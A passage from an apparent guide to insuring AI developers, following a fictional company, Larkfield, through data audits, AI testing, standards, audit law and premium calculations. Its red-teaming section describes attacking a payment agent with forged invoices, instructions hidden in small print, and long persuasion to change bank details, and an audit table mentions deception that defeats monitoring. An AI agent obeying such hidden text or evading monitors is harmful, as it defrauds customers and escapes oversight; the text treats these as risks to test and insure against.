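Some checks are quick enough to run on every file. Pirate libraries often publish a *hash* for each file, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. A computer can compare these with the hashes of Larkfield's files. A match is strong evidence that the library held the same file, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it didn't, because converting or editing a file changes its hash.

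For the slower examination, Larkfield provides a fixed list of the works, from which the underwriter draws 500 at random. The examiner looks for signs of an unlawful source, such as a pirate group's mark. If none of the 500 shows any, the 95% upper limit on the share of works with such signs is 3/500, or 0.6%, by the rule of three, which Larkfield also applied to its clean test runs. This limit equals 120 of the 20,000 works.

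Suppose instead that 25 of the 500 show signs. The best estimate is then 5%, or 1,000 works. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.97%

The 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 3.1% to 6.9%, or about 620 to 1,380 works. The underwriter should treat the 25 as known defects unless Larkfield can explain the signs. Nobody could list the other 975 or so still in the corpus, so the insurer would have to exclude them by description or examine more files.

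The underwriter can save money by starting with a small batch of files. If half the works carry recognisable signs of piracy, the chance that ten random files all look clean is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If five of the first ten files show these signs, the underwriter doesn't need to check the other 490 to know that the problem is serious.

These figures include only pirated files that the examiner can recognise. A pirated e-book with its marks removed may look exactly like a purchased one. To measure how often the examiner misses such files, the underwriter could ask publishers for 100 files they have traced to pirate libraries, and mix them into the sample without telling the examiner which they are. If the examiner recognises only 80, the 500 files provide about as much evidence as 400 perfectly examined ones, and the upper limit rises to 3/400, or 150 works. This correction assumes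 that Larkfield's pirated files, if it has any, are no harder to recognise than the publishers' files.

Larkfield could also bias the sample by deleting suspicious files before it supplies the list, so the underwriter should compare the list with an old backup. If 20 of the 500 sampled files will not open and the rest look clean, the underwriter shouldn't count those 20 as clean, because if all 20 were unlawful, the estimate would be 4%, or 800 works.

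Random sampling suits the books because the corpus is finished. Every work is on the list and has the same chance of selection, and examining one doesn't change the others. If the sample leaves too much doubt, the examiner can go through the remaining 19,500. But the examiner can't randomly sample next year's invoices. Last year's invoices can show how the agent handles last year's mix of customers and frauds, but that mix will change, and the agent may change too.

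### Four kinds of technical test

Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test for AI systems. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. It could show whether Larkfield's model reads documents about as well as its competitors' models, which helps an underwriter sort applications. It is a poor basis for pricing one product, because its tasks do not use the customers' own invoices. A developer can also train its model on published benchmark questions and raise its score without improving the product.

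A *performance evaluation* tests one system on the work it will do once deployed. Larkfield's 3,000 runs were such an evaluation, though a weak one if the invoices were unusually tidy. An underwriter would get better evidence by having an independent tester choose the invoices, keep them secret until the test, and confirm that customers use the tested version.

In *red teaming*, specialists try to make the system fail. They might forge an invoice, hide an instruction in its small print, or spend ten messages persuading the agent that a supplier has changed banks. Trout and colleagues recommend such long exchanges because a model that refuses the first request may comply by the tenth. Red teaming can show how serious a failure could be, but it does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. If the specialists succeed in 8 of 200 attempts, that doesn't mean 4% of customers' payments will go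 wrong, because they chose attacks they expected to work. A report of no successes means little unless it states how long they tried and what they were not allowed to test.

*Chaos testing* introduces a fault into a working system to see how the rest of it responds. Testers could cut the agent's connection to the bank halfway through a payment. A badly designed system might try again and pay twice instead of stopping and alerting someone. In a product made of several agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others pass on the mistake. Testers should run all of these tests on a copy of the system that cannot reach a live bank account.

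Larkfield most needs red teaming, because its current evidence includes no tests with forged invoices or attempts to change bank details, and another high benchmark score would not fill that gap.

### Standards and certificates

Instead of some of these checks, Larkfield might offer the underwriter a certificate for *ISO/IEC 42001*, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The International Organization for Standardization, which co-publishes the standard, is unrelated to the ISO that drafts insurance forms. According to Trout and colleagues, the standard requires a company to define and document how it verifies its systems, but sets no score that a system must reach. A company with weak tests could therefore hold a certificate if it managed and documented them properly.

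*AIUC-1* is narrower and more demanding. It applies to AI agents in business use, prescribes specific safeguards, and requires agents to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. AIUC writes the standard, revises it quarterly, and ties its insurance to it. Trout and two of his co-authors work at AIUC, a conflict they declare. They compare the standards using only the published texts, so the comparison cannot show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

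AIUC-1 also has no controls for companies that supply the underlying model. Larkfield supplies its own model, so the underwriter might learn little about the 20,000 works from a certificate for the agent.

Larkfield may get more help with its legal defence from the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body. The framework is voluntary guidance and offers no certificate. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to consult it more than ISO/IEC 42001 when deciding what care was reasonable, as they have done with NIST's cybersecurity guidance.

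### Audits with internal access

An auditor with access to internal records can check claims that an outside tester has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for developers of the most capable AI systems. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. Two of his co-authors work at AIUC, and AVERI staff helped write the report on AI insurance, so agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation.

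| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions, with limited internal information | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; test logs, decision records, staff interviews and some training data | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
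| 3 | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. When they wrote in January 2026, they knew of early audits at the first level but considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

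Larkfield's underwriter could use two methods from the second level, though Larkfield doesn't need a full frontier audit. An auditor could rerun a sample of the 3,000 tests to see whether Larkfield reported them accurately, and check that the tested model is the one customers use.

Even an expensive audit might not examine the books in the training data. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but not copyright. An auditor may see the training data without asking where it came from, so the underwriter has to include that question in the auditor's instructions.

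### What the new laws and the White House accord require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but annual audits become mandatory a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law firm Akerman says these audits test whether a developer follows its own stated protocols. A developer with undemanding protocols could therefore pass.

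The protocols deal mainly with catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, judging from the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor checking them would have little reason to ask how a developer obtained its books. Larkfield is probably too small for the law to apply anyway.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when its governor signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate *independent verification organisations* to assess AI systems, but doesn't require developers to hire one. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit could help Larkfield show that it took care, but a claimant could quote any criticism that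 Larkfield had ignored.

AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct covered audits, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an audit done only for an insurer may not count as a covered audit.

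The dates in the laws suggest that underwriters will have to wait until after 2027 for audits they can use, although a policy analyst told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 could produce evidence sooner, but only about a few companies. President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to maintain technical controls, have an internal team check them, and engage an independent external auditor or evaluator. A board committee receives the reports and oversees repairs. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could announce successful audits after very different examinations, so an underwriter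 should ask for the report that went to the board.

### Who pays the auditor, and who is liable for its mistakes

An auditor that depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. California's SB 813 allows a developer to pay its assessor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because a critical auditor may lose the next contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If Larkfield paid $400,000 to an audit firm with $2m of annual fees, it would provide 20% of those fees.

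The prospect of a job at the audited company can create the same problem. An early version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final version mentions only a general rule against conflicts of interest and a ban on seeking or accepting a job at the company during the audit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if an audit misses a danger. This would suit Larkfield's underwriter, which could choose the auditor, set the questions and receive the report directly. However, an insurer may want a harsh report to justify an exclusion, and a managing general agent that earns commission on another insurer's capital may want a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and don't recommend a particular model.

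An independent auditor can verify little without access to the developer's records. The audit report should list what the auditor asked to see and what the developer refused to provide. If Larkfield gives no good reason for withholding its download logs, the underwriter should assume that the logs might be damaging. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same approach to auditors, and financial auditors already follow it.

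An honest auditor can also be wrong. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* considers what happens if an outside firm certifies a model that later causes harm. Chubb expects someone who relied on the certificate to bring a negligence claim against the firm, which would probably fall under the firm's professional liability policy. It also expects disputes over contractual limits and whether outsiders were entitled to rely on the certificate.

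Suppose an auditor carelessly reports that the agent cannot change bank details, but the agent later does, and Larkfield's insurer pays $20m for the resulting loss. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the insured's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But if Larkfield's contract caps the auditor's liability at its $400,000 fee, the insurer can normally recover no more than that by using Larkfield's right. To sue on its own behalf, the insurer would generally have to show that the auditor knew the insurer would rely on the report. Before offering cover, the insurer should therefore ask for a *reliance letter*, in which the auditor agrees that the insurer may rely on its findings, and check that the auditor has its own insurance.

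### Recording what remains unknown

Checking ends with a record of what the underwriter still doesn't know. Suppose the 500 sampled works show no signs of piracy and the examiner recognised 80 of the publishers' 100 files. The red team cannot start until after the date when Larkfield wants cover to begin. The record might look like this:

| Question | Evidence | 95% upper limit | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
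| How many works came from an unlawful source? | No signs in 500 random files; examiner recognised 80 of 100 test files | 150 works | Whether Larkfield's files are harder to recognise; whether lawful copies may be used for training |
| How often does the agent fail on ordinary invoices? | 3,000 runs with no costly failure | 0.1% of runs | Whether customers' invoices resemble the test invoices |
| How often does it pay forged invoices or accept false bank details? | None | None | The failure rate, and how many attempts fraudsters will make |

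The record should also give the model version, the date of each check and the name of whoever carried it out. An underwriter can use the first two limits as the cautious end of a range.

The underwriter has no data on forged invoices, so it must either exclude them or price them on judgement. If it assumes that one forgery in 50 will succeed, it should label that figure as an assumption and record who chose it and why. A colleague can then challenge the figure, and the red team's results can replace it.

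## Pricing a risk that cannot be fully audited

The underwriter has to price the policy from an incomplete record. They can start by setting a price before anyone has sampled Larkfield's files, when they know only that 20,000 works have no receipts. Comparing that price with the price after an audit shows what the audit is worth.

### What the premium pays for

A premium has to pay the claims the insurer expects, its running costs, and a return to the investors whose capital stands behind its promises. The underwriter adds an *uncertainty loading* if the estimate of claims may be wrong, and an *accumulation loading* if one cause could produce claims under many policies:

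premium = (expected payments + uncertainty loading + accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − share of premium for costs and profit)

Only the part of a loss between $5m and $30m counts towards expected payments. Suppose a claim over the books would cost one of three amounts, the largest being the total at the Bartz settlement rate.

| Total loss | Chance, given a claim | Insurer pays | Chance × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
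| $3m | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| $15m | 35% | $10m | $3.5m |
| $60m | 15% | $25m | $3.75m |

The average loss is $15.75m, but the insurer's average payment is $7.25m. If Larkfield has a 5% chance of such a claim each year, the insurer expects to pay 5% of $7.25m, or $362,500 a year. If it needs 35% of the premium for costs and profit, the premium before any loading is $362,500 ÷ 0.65, or about $558,000.

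A $558,000 premium cannot cover a $25m claim, so the insurer has to keep other capital available, and part of its profit pays investors a return on that capital. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) includes a separate charge for this. In its main example, the premium is the expected payments plus 15%, plus 6% of the required capital. The required capital is the insurer's average payment in the worst 5% of years minus its average payment over all years.

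Larkfield's insurer would pay $7.25m on average in the worst 5% of years. The premium would therefore be

1.15 × $362,500 + 0.06 × ($7,250,000 − $362,500) ≈ $830,000

About half of this is the cost of capital. The calculation treats Larkfield as the insurer's only customer, so it probably overstates the cost. An insurer with 100 unrelated policies rarely has to pay large claims on many of them in the same year, so it can use the same capital to support them all. The examples below return to the simpler 35% charge.

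### Testing a formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for pricing AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

*Severity* is what an incident costs. Insurers would estimate it from incident records, similar losses that did not involve AI, and red teaming. *Probability* is the chance of an incident per unit of use, which insurers can estimate from performance evaluations until they have enough claims. *Exposure* is the amount of use, ideally measured by the number of calls to the model instead of the company's revenue. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry that uses it.

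The formula suits frequent, similar failures, such as an agent's small invoice errors. It works less well for Larkfield's insured layer, because an insurer can't find its average payment by subtracting the retention from the average loss. The average claim over the books costs $15.75m, and subtracting the $5m retention gives $10.75m. The insurer's average payment is actually $7.25m, because losses below the retention don't offset its payments on larger ones, and the limit caps those payments.

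Use is also a poor measure of Larkfield's exposure from the books. If customers doubled their use of the agent, the formula would double the price of coverage for copying that Larkfield finished years ago.

Multiplying the factors can count the same fact twice. If a safeguard halves the agent's failures in testing, the lower failure rate already reflects it, and a further reduction for system design would reward Larkfield again. Multiplying also makes the charge for accumulation depend on expected payments. A 50% loading adds $36,250 to expected payments of $72,500 but $398,750 to expected payments of $797,500, even though a flaw in a shared supplier could cost the insurer $25m under either policy. It would be better to add the cost of accumulation separately, as in the formula at the start of this section's calculation.

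Trout and colleagues give no values for the multipliers, so an underwriter can use their list to check for omissions but not to calculate a premium.

### Charging for doubt

A probability is *ambiguous* if there is too little data to estimate it or experts disagree about it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $1,000 loss at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts both equally. The expected loss is $200, the same as if both had said 20%. An insurer that cared only about its average profit would charge the same premium in both cases.

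Insurers charge more for ambiguous risks. In an experiment in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), professional actuaries advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. They recommended considerably higher prices when the chance of a loss was ambiguous, and higher prices when the computers would all fail together than when each might fail independently. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports the same dislike of ambiguity in surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, some of whom volunteered that they would rather not insure such risks at all.

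The actuaries' notes show how they reached their prices. For a $100,000 loss with a known 35% chance, one recommended exactly the expected loss of $35,000. When the chance was ambiguous, the same actuary added 25% and wrote "Conf factor" beside the calculation. Another multiplied an ambiguous $1,000 expected loss by 100/70 and rounded the result to $1,450. The second calculation is weaker evidence of an ambiguity loading, because an insurer would also multiply by 100/70 to reserve 30% of a premium for expenses.

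A 25% uncertainty loading would raise Larkfield's premium from $558,000 to about $697,000, but there is little basis for choosing 25% over any other figure. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that actuaries could add a percentage, add an amount that grew with the spread of possible losses, or set premiums high enough to keep the risk of exhausting the insurer's reserves below a chosen level. The literature gave actuaries little guidance on how large the first two adjustments should be.

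Insurers competing for a policy have a good reason to raise their quotes, because the winning quote is likely to come from an insurer that underestimated the risk. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Suppose the true chance of a claim against Larkfield is 5%, and five insurers estimate it at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. Their estimates are right on average, but Larkfield's broker will probably choose the lowest quote. The insurer that estimated 3% charges about $335,000 and can expect to pay $362,500 in claims, before its own costs.

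The loading should fall as evidence improves. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, separate losses a company can reduce through its own effort from losses caused by AI's unpredictability, and suggest adjusting the premium as people learn more. A year of well-recorded use could justify a lower loading for Larkfield's agent, but the underwriter would need an examination of the files or a clearer legal ruling to lower it for the books.

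### When many policies share one cause

Uncertainty costs an insurer more when it could be wrong about all its customers at once. An insurer might sell the same policy to 100 developers like Larkfield. Depending on how the courts rule on training, either 1% or 9% of them will face a claim each year, with equal probability. The average is still 5%, so the insurer collects $55.8m in premiums. If the courts rule against the developers, it can expect nine claims and payments of $65.25m.

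Selling more policies does not remove this risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the reason in a formula. Let *q* be the chance of the bad outcome, and *d* the difference it makes to the insurer's average payment per policy. As the number of policies grows, the variance of that average payment falls towards

*q*(1 − *q*)*d*²

but not to zero. In the example, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 8% of $7.25m, or $580,000. However many policies the insurer sells, the standard deviation of its average payment stays above $290,000 a policy.

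The insurer may still be able to afford that uncertainty. The bad ruling adds $29m to its average total payments across 100 policies. At 6% a year, capital to cover that increase would cost about $17,400 a policy each year. The insurer would also need capital for ordinary bad luck, but it could include the cost of both in the premium.

A single cause that exhausted the limit on every policy would be much harder to insure against. The insurer could then owe $2.5bn on the 100 policies in one year, and holding that much capital at 6% would cost $1.5m a policy, nearly three times the $558,000 premium. If the developers were instead divided equally among five suppliers whose failures were unrelated, the insurer might hold only enough capital for one supplier to fail. That would be $500m, at a cost of $300,000 a policy, but it would not be enough if two suppliers failed in the same year.

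Trout and colleagues identify several possible shared causes:

- a court ruling or new law that expands liability
- an outage at one of the three companies that provide roughly 60% of cloud computing
- a fault in a model or widely used tool
- a weakness common to many kinds of agent
- harmful interactions between agents that each work properly alone

They point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US general liability market close to collapse in the 1980s. That is the most relevant example for Larkfield. Larkfield trained its own model, so it would lose little protection if its policy excluded failures by outside model providers, but its agent may still depend on the same cloud company or payment service as its competitors.

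Trout and colleagues think accumulation from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly. Many developers can switch to another model if one fails, and frequent updates remove old weaknesses. But updates can also introduce the same new fault everywhere at once, so an underwriter should ask which suppliers its customers share before setting the loading.

### Clean developers leave the pool

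The 5% chance of a claim used for Larkfield is an average that may fit very few developers. Suppose 60% of developers with incomplete records obtained their works lawfully. These *clean* developers have a 1% chance of a claim each year, because a court could still reject fair use or find that a model's output infringes. The other 40% have an 11% chance.

| Developer | Chance of a claim in a year | Insurer's expected payments | Premium |
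|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | $72,500 | About $112,000 |
| Other | 11% | $797,500 | About $1.23m |
| Average of both | 5% | $362,500 | About $558,000 |

If the underwriter cannot tell the developers apart, it has to charge everyone $558,000. A developer that bought its books but has lost the receipts may consider that far too expensive. If half the clean developers leave, the average chance of a claim rises to 6.7%, and the premium has to rise to $749,000. More clean developers then leave, and once they have all gone, the premium reaches $1.23m. An insurer that kept charging $558,000 to those who remained would expect to pay nearly $800,000 in claims on each policy.

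A clean developer can avoid paying the average premium by buying a $150,000 audit. Its insurance then costs $112,000, for a total of $262,000, which is $296,000 less than the average premium. The saving should be larger at renewal, since the auditor would need to examine only data added since the first audit.

This assumes the audit is always right. If it wrongly passes one in five of the riskier developers, the average claim chance among all developers that pass is about 2.2%, and their premium must be about $243,000. A clean developer still saves about $165,000 in the first year. If the audit wrongly passes half the riskier developers, the premium for all that pass rises to about $390,000 and the saving shrinks to about $17,000. An imperfect audit can therefore be worth buying, but the developer should not pay as much for a much weaker one.

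### Why a developer may not look

The audit is attractive to a developer that has good reason to think it is clean. Larkfield doesn't know. If it has the same 60% chance as the rest of the group, its average premium after an audit would be

0.6 × $112,000 + 0.4 × $1.23m ≈ $558,000

Larkfield can already get that price without an audit, so on average the audit costs $150,000 and saves nothing on the premium. For a one-year policy, Larkfield would have to be at least 73% confident that it was clean for an audit to pay for itself. Over three years at unchanged prices, it would need to be about 64% confident.

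Larkfield's calculation would change once clean developers began buying audits. Underwriters could reasonably suspect any developer that refused one, and raise the price of unaudited cover towards $1.23m. Larkfield could then expect an audit to save it about $519,000 after the auditor's fee, as long as a bad result left it no worse off than before.

A bad audit result could leave Larkfield much worse off. If the auditor matches the files to a pirate library, an underwriter has good reason to exclude them from cover altogether. Larkfield would save the premium but would have to pay the insurer's share of any loss. At an 11% chance of a claim, it would have a 3.85% chance each year of paying an extra $10m and a 1.65% chance of paying an extra $25m. It would also have to disclose the finding to later insurers, and could face the highest statutory damages if it continued copying the books.

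The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the underlying problem in 1971. People can share a risk while none of them knows who will suffer the loss. If they find out before agreeing to share it, those who are safe have no reason to take part, and the others can't find anyone to insure them. Even free, accurate information can therefore make everyone worse off, as judged before anyone knows who will suffer the loss.

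A similar problem affected underground fuel tanks in the United States. Kunreuther and colleagues report that many owners, particularly small businesses, were reluctant to pay about $1,000 for a leak test. Cleaning up a leak could cost from $7,500 to more than $1m. Few insurers would cover tanks whose condition they did not know.

Hirshleifer's argument is weaker when people can use the information to prevent harm. If an audit led Larkfield to stop using pirated files, and that cut its annual chance of a claim from 11% to 8%, the audit would prevent an average of about $472,500 in losses a year. It would be worth buying for Larkfield and its insurer together, but Larkfield might refuse it for fear of losing its cover.

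### Agreeing terms before the audit

Larkfield and its insurer can reduce that fear by agreeing on the terms for each possible result before anyone looks. The insurer might promise a $25m limit for $112,000 a year if the works are clean, and the same limit for $1.23m a year if they are not. Larkfield would know that it could keep its cover, but a bad result would still cost it about $1.1m more a year.

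Larkfield could remove the price risk by paying part of the premium in advance. It would pay a nonrefundable $446,000 before the audit and $112,000 afterward, whatever the auditor found, for a total equal to the average premium of $558,000. If the result was clean, Larkfield would have no reason to switch insurers, because others would also charge $112,000 and it could not recover the first payment.

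This plan depends on Larkfield knowing as little as it says. A developer that privately puts its chance of being clean at only 20% ought to pay about $1m, but would get the same cover for $558,000. The insurer can require named staff to declare that they have not examined the files and know of no evidence about where the files came from. Some developers will still have informal suspicions, and those developers will want the guarantee most.

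Because of the known-loss rule, the policy has to be in force before the audit starts, so an offer that the insurer can withdraw after reading the report would not help. A one-year guarantee would not help much either. With an 11% chance of a claim each year, the chance of at least one in five years is about 44%, and three-quarters of that risk comes after the first year. In California, the guarantee also could not cover Larkfield's own wilful acts.

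A limited guarantee is more realistic. The insurer could promise $25m of cover after a clean result and $10m after a bad one. The smaller limit would reduce the insurer's average payment per claim to $5m, so the premium would be about $846,000 at an 11% chance of a claim. Larkfield would keep some protection, and the insurer would lose less if it had misjudged the developers who accepted the offer.

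### What 3,000 clean runs imply for the price

The underwriter has test results for the agent but no failures to count. Bayesian statistics can turn these results into an expected failure rate, but the underwriter must first choose a *prior*, an assumption about the rate made before seeing the results.

A *uniform prior* treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It changes the estimate as much as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record would. A *Jeffreys prior* gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success. Statisticians use either prior when they have little earlier evidence.

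| Prior | Expected failure rate | Failures in 1,000,000 runs | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 ÷ 3,001 | About 167 | $333,000 |
| Uniform | 1 ÷ 3,002 | About 333 | $666,000 |

A single failure could cost $100,000, but the table assumes that a typical one costs $2,000 because the customer recovers most of the money. If the insurer paid every loss from the first dollar, the premium would be about $513,000 under one prior and $1.02m under the other. More tests without failures would lower both premiums, but one would still be about twice the other. Finding failures would make the estimated failure rate depend less on the prior. After ten failures in 3,000 runs, the two priors would imply 3,499 and 3,664 failures a year, a difference of less than 5%.

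The disagreement hardly matters for Larkfield's actual policy, because both estimates are far below the $5m retention. Even if the policy counted ordinary failures as one claim, they would have to reach 2,500 a year, a failure rate of 0.25%, before the insurer paid anything. If customers' invoices resemble the tests, the chance that the true rate is higher is about one in 1,800 under the uniform prior.

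The insurer is much more likely to pay because of a shared fault or one very large loss. If a faulty update made the agent repeat every payment for two days, about 5,500 failures at $2,000 each would cost $11m. The insurer would pay $6m if the policy counted them as one claim. Larkfield tested only one version of the agent, 3,000 times, so it learned almost nothing about how often an update would introduce such a fault. Even with a perfect prior, the underwriter would have no basis for pricing the insured layer.

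### Pricing an agent from its logs

A *trace*, the record of what an agent did during a task, can help an underwriter see which customers are exposed to large losses. Xu and colleagues price each task using its trace, the customer, and the value of what the agent could damage, a method they call *trace-economic underwriting*.

Their software first sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading a file, moving money or deleting data. It then scores each action on five things: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs in the task, and how clearly a loss can be traced to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data counts as harmless. Fixed rules combine the scores with the customer's circumstances to estimate the chance and size of a claim. Deductibles and limits then determine the insurer's expected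 payment.

Xu and colleagues compared a single price with separate pricing for each task, using 25,000 simulated tasks across four types of customer. The single price differed from the estimated loss by an average of $17,700 a task. Pricing each task separately reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and left the pool, which drove up the price for the riskier customers who stayed.

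The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method's own rules generated the losses it had to predict. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but it checked only whether the rules were reasonable. Xu and colleagues had no closed claims to show whether insurers had paid those amounts. When they tested the underlying risk score on 5,000 real coding tasks, it scored 0.637 at distinguishing failures, where 0.5 is chance. They present their results as a comparison of pricing methods rather than as rates an insurer could charge.

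The simulations also show that accurate individual prices do not protect an insurer from bad years. Even with detailed traces, premiums that charged too little for extreme losses failed to cover claims and administrative costs. Adding the full average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes to the premium raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. On 1,000 real coding tasks, using the traces to decide when a person should intervene reduced that average by 72%. Better pricing alone did not reduce it, because it only changed who paid for losses.

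Larkfield's agent suits this method better than a general assistant because it has a narrow job and produces comparable records. The underwriter could use the agent's logs to see which customers let it change bank details or make large payments, but the logs would not help price the risk from the 20,000 books.

### What breast-cancer screening can teach

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki had better evidence on losses because they studied an AI system that reads mammograms, and mammography has decades of malpractice claims. They modelled one service screening 50,000 patients a year and another making 6,000 diagnostic examinations. They assumed 2% of missed cancers led to a paid claim, and averaged the results over 100 sets of 1,000 cost scenarios. Their screening premiums were 24% above expected payments and their diagnostic premiums 20% above, close to the 22–32% loading in American medical liability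 insurance.

They found that a developer could greatly change its risk without changing its model. The system scores each scan, and someone has to choose the cutoff for further examination. Choosing the cutoff that gave the most correct answers produced worst-case losses 77% higher in screening and 297% higher in diagnosis than choosing the cutoff that minimised those losses. A missed cancer can cost far more than an unnecessary examination, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

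Larkfield faces the same choice when its agent decides whether to ask a person about a suspicious invoice. If asking costs $5 and paying a forged invoice costs $100,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of forgery exceeds about one in 20,000. An agent tuned only for accuracy would wait until forgery was more likely than not. An underwriter should request the chance of forgery at which the agent asks a person, as well as the agent's accuracy.

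However, requiring the safest setting can cost more than it saves. A screening service that already minimised its average losses became slightly worse off under the insurance contract, because it valued the reduction in extreme losses at less than the cost of the extra examinations. The study also assumes that the insurer knows the range of possible losses and can verify the setting. Larkfield can prove its setting, but neither it nor the insurer has comparable claims data for payment agents.

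### Scenarios, lower limits and refusals

Without such data, the underwriter can price specific scenarios in which a loss could reach the insured layer. The total losses and probabilities below are assumptions, and each scenario counts as one claim.

| Scenario | Total loss | Insurer pays | Chance in a year | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update repeats every payment for two days | $11m | $6m | 2% | $120,000 |
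| Fraudsters find a forgery that works and send it to hundreds of customers | $20m | $15m | 1% | $150,000 |
| The agent leaks supplier records, and Larkfield owes uncapped indemnities | $40m | $25m | 0.5% | $125,000 |

The expected payments total $395,000, which gives a premium of about $608,000. Halving all the probabilities lowers the premium to $304,000, and doubling them raises it to $1.2m. The premium is still uncertain, but colleagues can use the calculation to see which assumptions to challenge. Engineers can judge how quickly Larkfield would notice a faulty update, and lawyers can check whether the indemnities have no cap.

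Insurers have priced rare disasters with little data before. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s. This is encouraging, but those insurers could inspect a small number of plants that changed slowly, whereas Larkfield may update its agent every month.

A lower limit reduces how much the insurer can lose if its estimates are wrong. With a $10m limit, the insurer would pay $6m in the first scenario and $10m in each of the others. Expected payments would fall to $270,000 and the premium to about $415,000. Larkfield would save about a third of the premium, while the insurer's largest possible payment would fall by 60%. Alternatively, the insurer could keep the $25m limit but pay no more than $5m for forged invoices, and the premium would be about $454,000.

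The underwriter should recalculate the price using the highest probabilities it considers plausible. If the chance of the leak could be one in 20 instead of one in 200, the premium for the original $25m limit would rise from $608,000 to about $2.3m. If Larkfield won't pay that, an underwriter with no evidence for the lower probability should reduce the limit for leaks or exclude them. Larkfield could also cap its indemnities and ask for a new price.

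An underwriter should decline a risk at any coverage limit if a loss is nearly certain, if the applicant refuses to share important evidence without a good reason, or if one event could cost the insurer more than it can pay across all its policies. Trout and colleagues warn that when a single loss can dwarf all the others, selling more policies can increase the potential catastrophic loss faster than it brings in premiums. Charging Larkfield more would not help if the insurer had already sold the same coverage to too many companies with the same weakness.

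## Writing conditions based on diligence, and whether they work

Larkfield's premium is fair only while the company stays roughly as the underwriter found it. A week after cover begins, Larkfield could train a new model on the 20,000 works or let the agent make larger payments. The underwriter therefore turns each finding into a policy term.

| Finding | Term | Kind of term |
|---|---|---|
| The test system can reach a live bank account | Larkfield must cut the connection before the policy starts | Requirement before cover begins |
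| The agent reads strangers' invoices and can change bank details | A person must confirm every change by phone | Continuing duty |
| Larkfield may update the agent every month | Larkfield must report each new model version, tool or permission within five working days | Duty to report changes |
| The agent rarely asks a person about suspicious invoices | The premium falls if Larkfield makes it ask sooner | Price incentive |

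The insurer can easily enforce a requirement before cover begins, because it checks once and refuses to start the policy if Larkfield hasn't met it. But Larkfield could reconnect the test system a month later. A safeguard that has to stay in place needs a continuing duty, which Larkfield is more likely to breach by accident. If its staff confirm 2,000 changes of bank details by phone in a year and forget one, the insurer should be able to refuse a claim only for a loss that results from the missed call.

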